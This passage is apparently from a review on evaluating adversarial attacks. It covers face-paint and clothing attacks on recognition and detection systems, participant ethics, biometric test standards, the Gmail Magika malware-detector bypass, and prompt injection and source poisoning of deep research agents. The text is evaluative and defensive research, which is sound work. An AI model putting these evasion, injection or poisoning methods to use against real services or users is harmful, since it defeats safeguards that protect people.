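US law requires researchers to consult an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks the ethics of research on people, for only some studies with human subjects. The review overstates this requirement by applying it to all such studies. The main federal regulation, known as the Common Rule, covers research that a participating federal agency conducts or funds. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for trials of the products it regulates. Many universities require IRB review for all their studies with human subjects, and Maryland extends the federal requirements to privately funded research. In many other states, a clothing company that pays for its own test may have no legal duty to consult a board.

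The Common Rule also exempts some low-risk studies, although universities usually want the review board's office to confirm the exemption. A shirt test gathers data about the wearer if it compares results by body shape or skin tone, though a researcher might argue that other shirt tests gather data only about the detector. An outside review is worthwhile even where the law doesn't require one, because the people who designed the attack are badly placed to judge what they may ask of volunteers.

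### Participants in 2025 and 2026

Recent practice is mixed. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested printed shirts and trousers on two actors, with approval from a university ethics committee. In *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), volunteers held a phone near their mouth to display an adversarial pattern. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) painted patterns on the faces of 20 people for *Adversarial Camouflage*.

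Two other teams used a phone to film photographs of faces on a laptop screen instead of live participants. *Ghost Attack* (2026) describes an optical illusion that fools face recognition, and *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a copper loop that disturbs the phone's camera.

| Study | Attack | People | Description of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Shirt and trousers | 2 | Aged 22 to 28, 178 to 188 cm tall |
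| Zhou and colleagues | Shirt, trousers and hat | Not reported | None |
| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | Printed patch | "Volunteers", number not reported | None |
| *From Pixels to Reality* | Pattern on a phone | 5 | Three women, two men |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | Face paint | 20 | White, African, South Asian and East Asian |
| *Ghost Attack* | Optical illusion | 0 | Faces on a screen |
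| *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* | Interference with the camera | 0 | 50 faces on a screen |

These studies are not a random sample of the field either, but they show that a paper can still be published in 2026 without stating how many people wore the attack. The patch study ran 180 trials, 20 at each of nine combinations of distance and angle, but readers can't tell whether the trials involved two people or twenty.

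Zhang and colleagues describe their two actors but report only the average success rate across both, although separate rates would have added one line to the paper. Against the strongest defence, the adversarial clothes succeeded in 64.84% of images. If each actor appeared in half of the images, this average could mean about 65% for both, or 100% for one and 30% for the other.

The teams that used laptop screens instead of people wanted tests that were easier to reproduce and arrange. *Ghost Attack* concludes that experiments with people would not change its main findings, because the software recognised the filmed photographs well and rarely flagged them as fake. This shows that the photographs were a usable baseline, but not that the illusion would affect a living face, which has depth and moves, to the same degree. Using photographs is easier to defend for electromagnetic interference,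 which acts on the camera, not the face.

A large number of participants can also mislead if they didn't wear the attack. *AuraMask* (2026), which develops photo filters against face recognition, surveyed 315 people in each of two rounds, a sample size calculated to be large enough to detect an effect. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) recruited 72 people aged 20 to 50. In both studies the participants judged how altered images looked, so the number of participants is no evidence of how well the attacks work on different faces. *AuraMask* paid participants 50 cents for a survey of about two minutes, whereas a wearer has to travel, change clothes and agree to be filmed by strangers, which helps explain why clothing trials are so much smaller.

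### Face paint on 20 people

Borsukiewicz and colleagues wanted a pattern that anyone could paint on before a protest. They used only stripes and chevrons, and a program adjusted the colours, widths and angles to make face-recognition models worse at matching a painted face with other photographs of the same person. They then had ChatGPT's image generator paint the best patterns onto 92 photographs of 32 people, and chose two of those patterns for a trial on real faces.

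Each participant posed in five positions at two distances, with a bare face, a random pattern and the two optimised patterns. This makes 40 photographs per person, or 800 for the 20 participants. The study contains 1,120 photographs, and the other 320 would match a second full set for eight people who normally wear glasses. Three painters needed 5 to 10 minutes per pattern. The light was steady and the image quality high, which made recognition easier than it would be on a street.

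The table gives the average accuracy of ten recognition models at matching photographs of the same person.

| Face | Generated images | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| No paint | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Random pattern | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Best optimised pattern | 26.2% | 80.2% |
| Other optimised pattern | 69.3% | 82.8% |

On real faces, the best pattern had an attack gain of about 19 percentage points. The random pattern accounts for nearly 5 of these, so the optimisation added about 15. Tests on the generated images ranked the patterns correctly but put the two optimised ones 43 points apart, compared with under 3 on real faces. Results also depended heavily on the model. With the best pattern, accuracy was 48.7% for one version of FaceNet, an older model, and above 90% for all three models with the newer transformer design.

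Several participants reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore an adversarial pattern. These reports are useful evidence that the attack can work on a commercial product, but the paper gives no count and no comparison with random paint. The team also broke down its results by demographic group, but with twenty people in four groups, each group had only about five, too few to detect any but very large differences.

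Earlier studies ran trials of similar size. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) tested make-up on 20 people in front of two cameras. A face recognition system identified them in 1.22% of frames with the adversarial make-up, 33.73% with random make-up and 47.57% with none. In *Adversarial Mask* (2021), a system identified 3.34% of people wearing a fabric mask printed with an adversarial pattern, and at least 83.34% of people wearing other masks. Both results are much stronger than the face-paint result, but the cameras, models and success measures differed, so they don't show that make-up or masks work better than paint.

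### How the wearer could change the result

Researchers have measured only a few of the ways in which a person could affect an attack.

| Characteristic | How it could matter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Posture | Folds and arms hide the pattern | Measured: Xu and colleagues' shirt did worse on a sitting wearer |
| Glasses | They cover some of the paint | Measured: painted faces 1.9 points easier to recognise with glasses |
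| Headwear | The head helps a detector find a person | Measured: success fell when the wearer removed a printed hat |
| Hang of the garment | Wrinkles distort the pattern | Simulated on one body |
| Body size and shape | The print covers a different share of the body | Digital tests of patch size and position |
| Height | The camera sees the print at a different angle | Geometry only |
| Skin reflectance | It changes exposure and the contrast with paint | Conjecture |
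| Face shape | It bends or stretches a painted pattern | Conjecture |
| Gait | It moves the cloth differently | Conjecture |
| Mobility aids | A wheelchair or walker covers part of the print | Conjecture, apart from the effect of sitting |

Zhou and colleagues' outfit worked much less well without its hat. When the wearer took the hat off, the average share of frames in which the detector missed the person fell from 86.2% to 61.7%, and the share of clips with no detection fell from 39.6% to 12.5%. The two clip percentages match 19 and 6 out of 48, the number of clips that the paper's supplement lists for each version of the outfit, so they probably don't come from the 200 clips mentioned in the main text. Someone who wears a hood or headscarf instead of the hat, or leaves their hair uncovered, might lose much of the protection.

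The same team simulated shirts in denim, cotton and chiffon, and the attack's success rate stayed between 90% and 92%. However, the same simulated "standard-size male" wore all the shirts, so the experiment did not test the attack on different bodies.

The best evidence on body size comes from digital patches. Zhang and colleagues set the width of a patch as a fraction of the diagonal of the box around the person. One detector's defence worked fairly well against patches of the usual size, but it no longer helped when the team made the patches 50% wider and designed them to beat it. A printed patch is the same size whoever wears it, so relative to the body it is about 18% wider on someone 155 cm tall than on someone 183 cm tall with similar proportions. It might therefore work better on the shorter person, but none of these studies tested this on people.

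The team also shifted the pattern on a simulated body to imitate printing errors and differences in shape. The shifts weakened the attack, but training with shifted patterns made it more robust. The researchers write that this makes the clothes work on different body shapes, but testing on two actors between 178 and 188 cm tall isn't enough to confirm that.

Height probably matters less through its effect on the camera's viewing angle. If a camera is 2.8 metres up and 3 metres away, its line of sight to the chest slopes down by about 26 degrees for the taller person in the example and 29 degrees for the shorter one.

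### Rules for testing biometric systems

Laboratories that test face and fingerprint scanners already follow an international standard for attacks involving people, ISO/IEC 30107-3. It sets out how to test and report presentation attacks, in which someone presents an object or a body feature to a sensor to interfere with the system. The attacker may want to impersonate another person or avoid recognition, so face paint fits the definition. A shirt worn to evade a person detector doesn't strictly fit, because the detector doesn't identify anyone.

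The standard groups attack objects into "species", which are sets of objects made by the same method from different people's features. Printed photographs of 15 faces would be one species, and silicone masks of the same 15 people another.

The organisations that apply the standard set their own pass marks. One is the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies products for logging in and checking identity. Its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) call for 15 test subjects and 14 species, six at Level A and eight at the more demanding Level B. For each species, the laboratory measures the share of impostor attacks that the complete product accepts, which must not exceed 15% or 7%, depending on the certification level. For remote identity checks that compare a selfie with an identity document, the limits are 7% for each species and 4% for all species together.

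Applying the 4% limit to each species separately reveals failures that an average would hide. Suppose a product rejects every attack from 13 species but accepts half of the attacks from the fourteenth. With equal numbers of attempts per species, the overall rate is only 3.6%, but the product fails because the rate for the fourteenth species is 50%.

The number 15 seems to be a compromise between cost and coverage. FIDO's revision history shows that a 2017 draft raised the number of subjects from 4 to 10, and a 2021 revision reduced it from 25 to 15 while adding two Level B species. Fifteen subjects may be fewer than 15 people, since up to four fingers of one person can count as separate subjects. *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), from the commercial testing laboratory iBeta, lists smaller groups for its second level of ISO testing. The test of whether a product could tell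 a living person from a fake used 10 people and 750 presentations, and the test of a full system used 6 people and 300 presentations. Both covered five species and allowed a 1% success rate.

FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) has separate headings for the age, gender and skin tone of people in attack tests. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program* reports that certification for face verification involves at least 10,000 test verifications and assesses accuracy across skin tones, ages and genders. According to FIDO's revision history, evaluating differences between demographic groups is optional. A group of 15 would in any case be too small to compare attacks reliably by skin tone.

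### What carries over to clothing and patches

Several of FIDO's rules would improve a clothing trial. FIDO requires the laboratory to test everything from the sensor to the final decision, with a fixed recognition threshold. It counts complete transactions, which may include several attempts and should last no more than 30 seconds. The equivalent for a shirt is one walk past the camera. FIDO also measures how often the product rejects genuine users, and a clothing trial similarly needs runs in plain clothes. Where FIDO reports results for each species, a clothing trial would report them for each garment design, with the worst result beside the average.

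The number of people used in tests of fake faces and fingerprints is hard to apply to clothing trials. Subjects in those tests mainly supply features for the laboratory to copy. In a clothing trial, the wearer's body is part of the attack, so there is more reason to include a variety of bodies. The pass marks from those tests don't apply at all, because someone hiding from cameras has to succeed every time.

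### Consent, privacy and physical risk

Before agreeing, participants need to know what the team will film, which software will process the recordings, who will see them, when the team will delete them and how to withdraw. The details depend on the attack. *From Pixels to Reality*, for example, included a test on Face++, a commercial face-recognition system. A team that plans to send images of faces to an outside company's servers has to say so beforehand, because it may be unable to get them back. Researchers should also avoid recruiting their own students and junior staff, who may find it hard to refuse.

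*Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface* (2026), a study of what facial reflections reveal in video calls, is a good example of careful data handling. The researchers recorded volunteers' faces during scripted tasks, without sound. They labelled the recordings with codes, stored them on encrypted servers and published pictures only of themselves. The codes don't make the recordings anonymous, because anyone who knows a volunteer can still recognise the face.

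Protecting participants' privacy can make results harder to check. Borsukiewicz and colleagues had consent and ethics approval, but under the terms of that approval they are not releasing the photographs of painted faces. Researchers in this position can still publish the pose, distance, pattern and match score for each photograph. They should withhold the numerical face templates, which could help someone find the participant in other pictures. In a small sample, exact age, height and ethnicity may also identify a person, so broader categories are safer.

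Most shirts and patches carry little physical risk, but infrared lights can harm the eyes, paint can irritate skin, and a mask or pair of glasses can block the wearer's view. Nobody should walk in front of a moving car to test whether its braking system detects them, since a dummy can take their place. At the end, the team should collect the garments and tell participants how often the garments failed, so that nobody overestimates how well they work.

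### Including people who face heavy surveillance

Albert and colleagues want trials to include the people most likely to need protection from surveillance. If researchers leave them out, these people bear the risk of relying on an attack that has never been tested on anyone like them. But taking part is also risky, because a recording made to test an anti-surveillance shirt links a participant's face to an interest in avoiding cameras, and police could obtain it through a leak or a court order.

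The review acknowledges that inexperienced researchers may harm marginalised participants, and its authors hope ethics boards will prevent this. But they also write that these boards often lack expertise and give little priority to fairness, so a board's approval is unlikely to be enough. Community organisations can help decide whether a trial is worthwhile and what data it should collect, and researchers should pay them for this work.

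Testing first with people at low risk can reduce the burden on those at higher risk. Skin reflectance, body shape and mobility aids vary among people at low risk as well, so a team can study many physical effects without recruiting protesters or undocumented migrants. If the shirt fails on the first group, the team has no reason to ask anyone at higher risk to try it. If it works, a second trial can cover what the first left out, such as particular styles of dress or the places where people expect to use it.

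### A recruitment plan for one shirt

Suppose an organisation wants to know whether a printed shirt hides adults from one model of doorway camera. It can afford to have 36 people wear the shirt for an hour each.

1. The team writes down the population, here adults who can pass through the doorway with or without a mobility aid, and submits the plan to an independent ethics review.
2. Three people of different sizes take part in a pilot, which the team uses to correct the procedure and leaves out of the results. If the shirt fails on most of the pilot walks, the trial stops there.
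3. The team recruits through public notices, a disability organisation and local community groups, and excludes its own staff and students. The screening form asks about clothing size, height, mobility aids and usual headwear, but not about immigration status, sexuality or arrests.
4. The team fills the places below. One person can count in several rows.

| Characteristic | Places among the 36 |
|---|---|
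| Shirt size | 12 small or medium, 12 large, 12 extra large or above |
| Skin reflectance, from a colour meter | 12 low, 12 medium, 12 high, spread across the shirt sizes |
| Height | At least 9 people under 165 cm and 9 over 180 cm |
| Mobility aid | At least 6 people |
| Headscarf, or hair that covers part of the print | At least 6 people |

5. Each person walks through the doorway 12 times, six times in the adversarial shirt and six in a plain shirt of the same cut, in random order. That makes 432 walks. At $40 per person, the payments come to $1,440.
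6. Participants can withdraw their recordings for 30 days. The team then deletes the remaining footage on a date that it gave them at the start.

Two wearers could also complete 432 walks, but they would be more likely to miss a problem that affects only some people. If the shirt fails for one adult in ten, a random pair has an 81% chance of including nobody it fails for, compared with 2% for a random group of 36. The plan is less likely to reveal problems within smaller groups. Twelve people in one shirt size would miss a problem that affects one in ten wearers of that size 28% of the time, and one that affects a quarter of them 3% of the time.

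The quotas deliberately over-represent some groups, so the overall success rate needs reweighting, as do the rates for different camera positions. The team should publish a line of results for every wearer, with the attack gain, the shirt size and broad ranges for the other characteristics. It should keep anyone the camera misses in the plain shirt and report who dropped out and why. Because the trial recruits no one under 18, its results shouldn't appear in advertisements for children's sizes.

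## Testing attacks on online services and language-model products

An online service can refuse a request, limit how many a user sends or close the user's account, whereas a doorway camera has to process whoever walks past. The service's owner can also change the software without notice. A tester who attacks only the model inside the service will miss these controls and changes.

### How a service changes the success rate

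Suppose a website uses an image model to block prohibited pictures, and an attack fools that model in 80% of attempts. The site also compresses each upload, runs a filter that looks for tampering, and checks the picture with a second model. It then sends a fifth of the uploads to human moderators, who catch half of the attacks they see. These figures are invented.

| Stage | Share of remaining attempts that pass | Success rate so far |
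|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 80% |
| Compression | 50% | 40% |
| Tampering filter | 70% | 28% |
| Second model | 60% | 17% |
| Human moderators | 90% | 15% |

Each figure in the middle column has to be measured on attempts that passed the earlier stages. Testers who measure the stages separately and multiply the results can be badly wrong. If half of the altered images survive compression and half get past the filter, multiplying gives a quarter, but anywhere from none to half of the images may do both.

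Query limits and account bans matter most to an attacker who has to learn from the service's answers, and they don't affect a tester with unlimited access to a copy of the model. If each query independently has a probability b of triggering a ban, the chance of completing n queries on one account is (1 − b)^n. An attack that needs 8,000 queries has a 45% chance of finishing if one query in 10,000 triggers a ban, and a 0.03% chance if one in 1,000 does.

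### Compression, detectors and human viewers

In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) measured three of these obstacles. They altered photographs of cats so that an image classifier would label them as dogs. Their black-box attacker could send images and read the classifier's confidence scores. They compared three established methods with their own, ECLIPSE, using 150 images for each method.

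| Method | Lost under 0.05 of confidence after JPEG compression | Lost under 0.3 | Detector's AUC | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 89.3% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 26.7% | 0.96 | 9% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0.63 | 27% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 4.7% | 0.73 | 82% |

AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random altered image a higher suspicion score than a random original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows why the stages are not independent. The Square Attack survived compression fairly well, but the detector nearly always recognised it. SimBA-DCT's images looked natural to most people but rarely survived compression.

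Panebianco and colleagues conclude that ECLIPSE achieved "adversarial success in 89% of cases" after compression, but 89% is the share of images whose confidence fell by less than 0.3. The attack stops as soon as the score for "dog" passes 0.5, so an image that started just above 0.5 and lost 0.25 would end near 0.25, and the classifier might no longer label it "dog". The share of images still labelled "dog" after compression is probably between 18.7% and 89.3%.

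The results for human viewers come from a survey of 127 people. The team allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.05 in the survey images, compared with 0.1 in the compression and detection tests, so the same images may not be able to pass all three tests. The respondents, probably mostly students, also knew to look for alterations, whereas a moderator may glance at a picture for a second among hundreds of others.

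The classifier was a standard network that simulated a remote service, so this was a digital test, not a trial on a live product. ECLIPSE needed a median of 8,125 queries per image. If a service allowed 100 queries per account, an attacker would need 82 accounts to alter a typical image.

### How much access outsiders have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could do with their systems. In 4.1% of cases, an outsider had the access needed for a white-box attack that alters the system's inputs, and in 34.6%, the access needed for a black-box version. They also asked how many queries an outsider could send, and compared the answers with the number that 11 published black-box attacks require.

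| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | 0 |

The remaining 19.1% gave no answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on the range that is least useful in practice. The mismatch is somewhat smaller than it appears in the table, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a service that allows a million. About 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries. ECLIPSE, which uses 8,125, would fit within the limits of between 17% and 24% of respondents.

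These figures describe access, not vulnerability, since nobody attacked the systems. The team recruited participants through social media, personal contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. They also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The survey dates from 2023 and is a weak guide to today's language-model products, many of which anyone can query.

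### Would a real attacker do this?

An attacker with enough access may still have an easier way to reach the same goal. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* about papers that propose defences against tiny changes to images and justify them on security grounds. They argue that such a paper should describe at least one plausible attacker who would be limited to tiny changes, and that its threat model should state where the starting image comes from and which changes would spoil the attack.

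Their example is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade software that recognises copyrighted video. The streamer can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with obvious changes to see the fight. People already do this, and a defence that stops only invisible changes would not stop them.

Small details of a product can remove the need for stealth. Gilmer and colleagues also consider a hidden command that makes a voice assistant unlock a door while the owner is in the room. If the assistant confirms commands aloud, the owner will notice anyway, so the attacker gains little by disguising the command. A tester should therefore check how the product responds before deciding how subtle the attack has to be.

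The title of a position paper by Apruzzese and colleagues (2023), "Real attackers don't compute gradients", makes a similar criticism. A gradient tells an attacker how to change each part of an input to increase the model's error, and most of the attacks in earlier sections depend on it. According to elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, Apruzzese and colleagues noted that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection software, which watches a network for break-ins. This is useful evidence about what defenders have seen but weaker evidence about what attackers have done, because a successful evasion raises no alarm.

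The usual reply is that testing with a very strong attacker reveals the worst case. elShehaby and Matrawy use this reasoning in their experiments. They admit that outsiders almost never have white-box access to an intrusion detector, but argue that a defence that holds against an attacker with that access should also hold against weaker ones.

This works only if the attack is the strongest available. elShehaby and Matrawy found that simple networks with a common component called ReLU resisted gradient attacks better, which they attribute partly to "gradient masking", where the attacker gets less gradient information from the network. Attackers using other methods don't need that information, so such a defence could look strong in the supposed worst case but fail against a simpler attack.

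Attacks also become easier once someone publishes working code or releases a model's parameters, and one that took specialists months may then take others an afternoon. A good trial therefore includes at least two attackers, one with ordinary tools and a single day, and one with expert knowledge and plenty of computing power. If the first succeeds 60% of the time and the second 90%, the system's owner has an urgent problem even if no attacker uses gradients. If the first succeeds only 1% of the time, the risk depends on who might want to pay for the second kind of attack.

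### The file-type detector in Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines a live product on which computing gradients was a sensible choice. The team, from Google and Google DeepMind, studied Gmail's malware scanning for attachments, which has three stages. First, a fast scan looks for signatures of known malware. If it finds none, the second stage identifies the file's type, such as PDF or Windows program, and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. That scanner then examines the file more closely. Running every specialised scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive.

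Magika, a neural network that Google had also released to the public, was one of the tools that identified file types. It reads at most 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The team attacked Magika because fooling it seemed much easier than fooling a malware scanner. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, the file may never reach the PDF scanner. Adding Magika had improved Gmail's accuracy on ordinary files but had also given attackers a new target.

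The public and production versions of Magika used the same parameters, so anyone could mount a white-box attack. The team tested 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types that Magika recognised.

| Test | Attacker's access | Bytes changed | Magika's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bytes, even if the file stops working | The target model itself | 5 | 90% |
| Only bytes that leave the file working | The target model itself | 13 | 90% |
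| Target retrained from a new random start | One stand-in model | 10 | 35% |
| Target with the final defence | 512 stand-in models, but no secret key | 50 | 20% |

The second row covers only about 70 files, ten for each of seven formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents. With no limit on the number of bytes, the attack succeeded on all of them.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of bytes changed is an imperfect measure of effort. People don't read attachments byte by byte, so changing 1,000 bytes isn't necessarily more noticeable than changing ten. They use the count because it helps compare defences and shows how few changes were needed to fool the original model.

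All four rows report model-level success. System-level success requires the malware to reach another person's inbox, and other parts of Gmail made that harder. The interface immediately blocked a file whose name ended in ".exe". A malicious file that kept its ".pdf" ending seemed to go to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika. The team had to remove or change the ending to get a file to Magika.

They then tried the complete attack with one malicious PDF. They chose a file that popular antivirus programs did not detect. They removed its ending and altered it to fool both Magika and older file-type tools. Gmail delivered it to a second account the team controlled. The file opened normally on one version of Ubuntu, but on other systems the recipient might have to restore the ending first.

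The paper's abstract claims that changing 13 bytes fools Magika 90% of the time and that this lets the team get malware through Gmail. The 90% applies only to fooling Magika. The evidence for Gmail is one delivered file, which supports the claim that malware can get through but gives no success rate. The team also reports no result for the most informative control, the same PDF with its filename extension removed but its bytes unchanged. Popular antivirus programs had missed this PDF, so Gmail's own PDF scanner might have missed it too.

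The team then tried two defences. Retraining the model reduced the attack's success to 35% at ten bytes, but an attacker who trained several stand-in models could regain most of the lost success. Training the model on attacked files made it more robust, but its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when the training covered changes of up to ten bytes, and to below 90% when it covered up to 15.

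Google's production defence scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten, and adds less than a microsecond per file. An attacker without the key cannot easily train a faithful copy of the model.

The fall from 90% at 13 bytes to 20% at 50 bytes overstates what the scrambling achieved, because the attacker also lost access to the target model. A fairer comparison is with an unscrambled target that the attacker can't see. The improvement still seems large by that comparison, since attacks built on many stand-in models came close to the white-box results. But someone who can send enough queries to the live system may do better than 20%, and enough random changes can also fool the model. Making random changes requires no gradients, and is the sort of easy attack that Gilmer and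 colleagues ask researchers to consider.

### When the service changes during or after the test

After Google deployed the defence, the 90% figure no longer applied to Gmail. Routine updates can have a similar effect, even when they aren't meant as a defence. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, also from 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy built three intrusion detectors and retrained them daily on a public dataset of network traffic. They attacked each detector using gradients from the current model and from the models of one and two days earlier.

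The table gives the share of malicious traffic that each detector missed under PGD, one of the three attacks. Each figure is 100% minus the reported recall.

| Detector | No attack | Current gradients | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0% | 49.9% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Convolutional network | 0% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

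The study's main graphs show accuracy, which can mislead because it combines missed attacks with false alarms. Under a different attack, FGSM, the convolutional network's accuracy dropped from 99.7% to 84.2%, but it still detected 99.5% of the malicious traffic. Nearly all the extra errors were false alarms, which would not help an intruder get in unnoticed.

The experiment covered three days and one dataset from 2018. The attacker relied on a single old model and changed the detector's input values directly, without sending any traffic. The Magika results suggest that attackers who expect updates can do better by building one attack against several models. Updates may also make a model vulnerable to inputs it previously handled correctly, as elShehaby and Matrawy point out. Retraining is therefore a reason to test the model again, and it doesn't show that an old attack has stopped working.

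Outsiders often can't tell when a service has been updated. If an attack works 90% of the time before an update and never afterwards, a trial with half its runs on each side will give a success rate of 45%, which is wrong for both versions. As a precaution, testers can send the same small set of ordinary and attacked inputs at the start of every day. A sudden change in the answers suggests an update and shows where to split the results. Language models often answer the same question differently, so each of these inputs needs to be sent several times. After an update, the tester should try the old attack unchanged and then allow the attacker a fixed amount of time to adapt it.

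### Research agents and other language-model products

A research agent is a language-model product that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations, which exposes it to text from strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a web page or message, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. An attacker can also poison the agent's sources with false or slanted information that contains no instructions.

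*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies of deep research agents and related search tools. Nineteen (55.9%) used simulated or offline material, 11 (32.4%) used the real web, and four (11.8%) inserted controlled content into real search results. According to the abstract, no study tested poisoning end to end on commercial products. The detailed findings limit this claim to commercial deep research products. The narrower claim is safer because the review also lists a study that manipulated AI search engines on the real web.

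Four of the nine studies of deep research agents used the real web, but they examined harmful requests, guardrails, false references and leaks through network traffic. One reason for the lack of tests that poison a live product's sources is ethical, since the tester has to publish misleading material where real users may find it. Live tests are also hard to repeat because search results change.

Offline tests avoid these problems but must simulate the search engine. Luo and colleagues ran 3,520 research tasks in an offline sandbox. Their attack, which planted misleading material without instructions, made the attacker's choice the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports. Prompt injection with the same budget hardly worked, and a filter for injected instructions did not stop their attack. The finding that their attack outperformed prompt injection is probably more reliable than the percentages,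 which depend on how easily the planted pages reach the agent.

Testers of a language-model product should count success separately at each stage of an attack. In Luo and colleagues' WARP experiment, a small edit to a popular user-written page led to its retrieval in 57% to 76% of runs and its citation in 38% to 51% of reports. A report that cites the page may still not reach the attacker's conclusion, and if it does, the reader may not act on it. For an email assistant, the stages might be reading the message, attempting the forbidden action, passing the product's permission check and completing the action.

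The WARP team studied which pages commercial products retrieved but did not poison any of those products. A tester can combine this kind of harmless observation with sandbox tests. Suppose a product retrieves a certain forum page in 60% of live runs, and in a sandbox, a poisoned copy of that page changes 25% of the reports that draw on it. The attack would then change an estimated 15% of the live product's reports, provided that the sandbox agent treats the page as the live product would.

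Testers can also try the attack on the live product using pages about an invented subject, such as a brand of kettle that doesn't exist. Few people will search for it, so the pages can do little harm. However, the pages have no competitors in the search results, which makes the attack look easier than it would be for a real brand. For assistants that handle email or files, testers can use new accounts that contain only made-up data.

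Public competitions, in which many people try to make a product misbehave, are good at finding weaknesses that one team would miss. Their totals are harder to interpret, because the share of entries that succeed mixes experts with beginners, and one successful message may appear thousands of times with small variations. Organisers should report whether contestants attacked the commercial product or a copy, which filters were on, how many tries each person had, who judged the results, and how many separate tasks and contestants the successes came from.

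Defences should be tested as carefully as attacks. Fourteen of the 34 studies evaluated a defence, but Luo and colleagues found that almost none tested it against an attacker who knew about it and adapted. One defence, which keeps an agent's searches close to the user's original question, reduced the rate of successful poisoning from 38.5% to 18.3%, but the test used only ten questions. The same approach failed against Luo and colleagues' own attack.

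### What to record

Testing someone else's service without permission can break its terms of use and sometimes the law, so the tester should get written permission or follow the company's published rules for security research. The test record should contain enough detail for another team to repeat the test or recognise that the service has changed. The right-hand column shows what Nasr and colleagues reported for their Gmail trial.

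| Entry | What to write down | The Gmail trial |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Product, model identifier and any known filters | Production Magika, with the same parameters as the public version |
| Dates | First and last run, and any sign of an update | "At the time of disclosing the attack" |
| Access | What the attacker knew, number of accounts, queries used | Full access to Magika; sender and recipient accounts under the team's control |
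| Settings | Subscription, region, tools, memory and safety options | Attachment without its usual file ending |
| Results | Attempts and successes at each stage, with controls | One modified PDF delivered |
| Permission | Who agreed, when and to what | Advance permission from the Gmail team |
| Protection of others | How the tester kept the attack away from real users | Malware sent only to the team's own account |
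| Disclosure | When the owner learned of the problem and what changed | Defence in production before publication; attack code withheld |

For a language-model product, the settings should include whether web search was on and whether the product asked the user to approve actions. If publishing the full attack would endanger users, the tester can give it to the company and publish only the design and the counts. The published version should also give the last date the attack worked, because the company may have fixed the problem before anyone reads about it.

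## Counting successes and stating the uncertainty

A success rate from a small test means little without a confidence interval. Nasr and colleagues got one altered PDF through Gmail. If that was their only attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

### How much a few runs can show

If testers calculate a 95% interval after every trial, the intervals will contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, as long as the attempts are independent and the conditions match the claim. For small counts, the safest choice is the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, which excludes only rates that would make the observed result very unlikely.

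Suppose an attack works in three runs out of three. If its true success rate is p, the chance of three successes is p³. The interval starts where this chance reaches 2.5%, at p = 0.025^(1/3) ≈ 29%, and extends to 100%. By the same reasoning, three failures out of three give an interval from 0% to 71%. The rooftop car tests ran each combination three times, so every combination taken alone has one of these two intervals.

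| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0–71% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 29–100% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 19–81% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69–100% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40–60% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 96–100% |

To claim with 95% confidence that a shirt works at least 95% of the time, a seller needs 59 successes without a failure. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. With one failure, the trial needs 93 attempts. Both figures are for a one-sided test, which checks only whether the rate is lower than claimed. The seller would need 72 straight successes for the lower end of the two-sided intervals in the table to reach 95%.

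Comparing attacks takes far more attempts. A tester needs nearly 400 independent attempts with each attack to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 50% and a 60% success rate.

The tester should also fix the number of attempts beforehand, because someone who keeps trying until the attack works will always have a success to report.

### Why video frames are not separate trials

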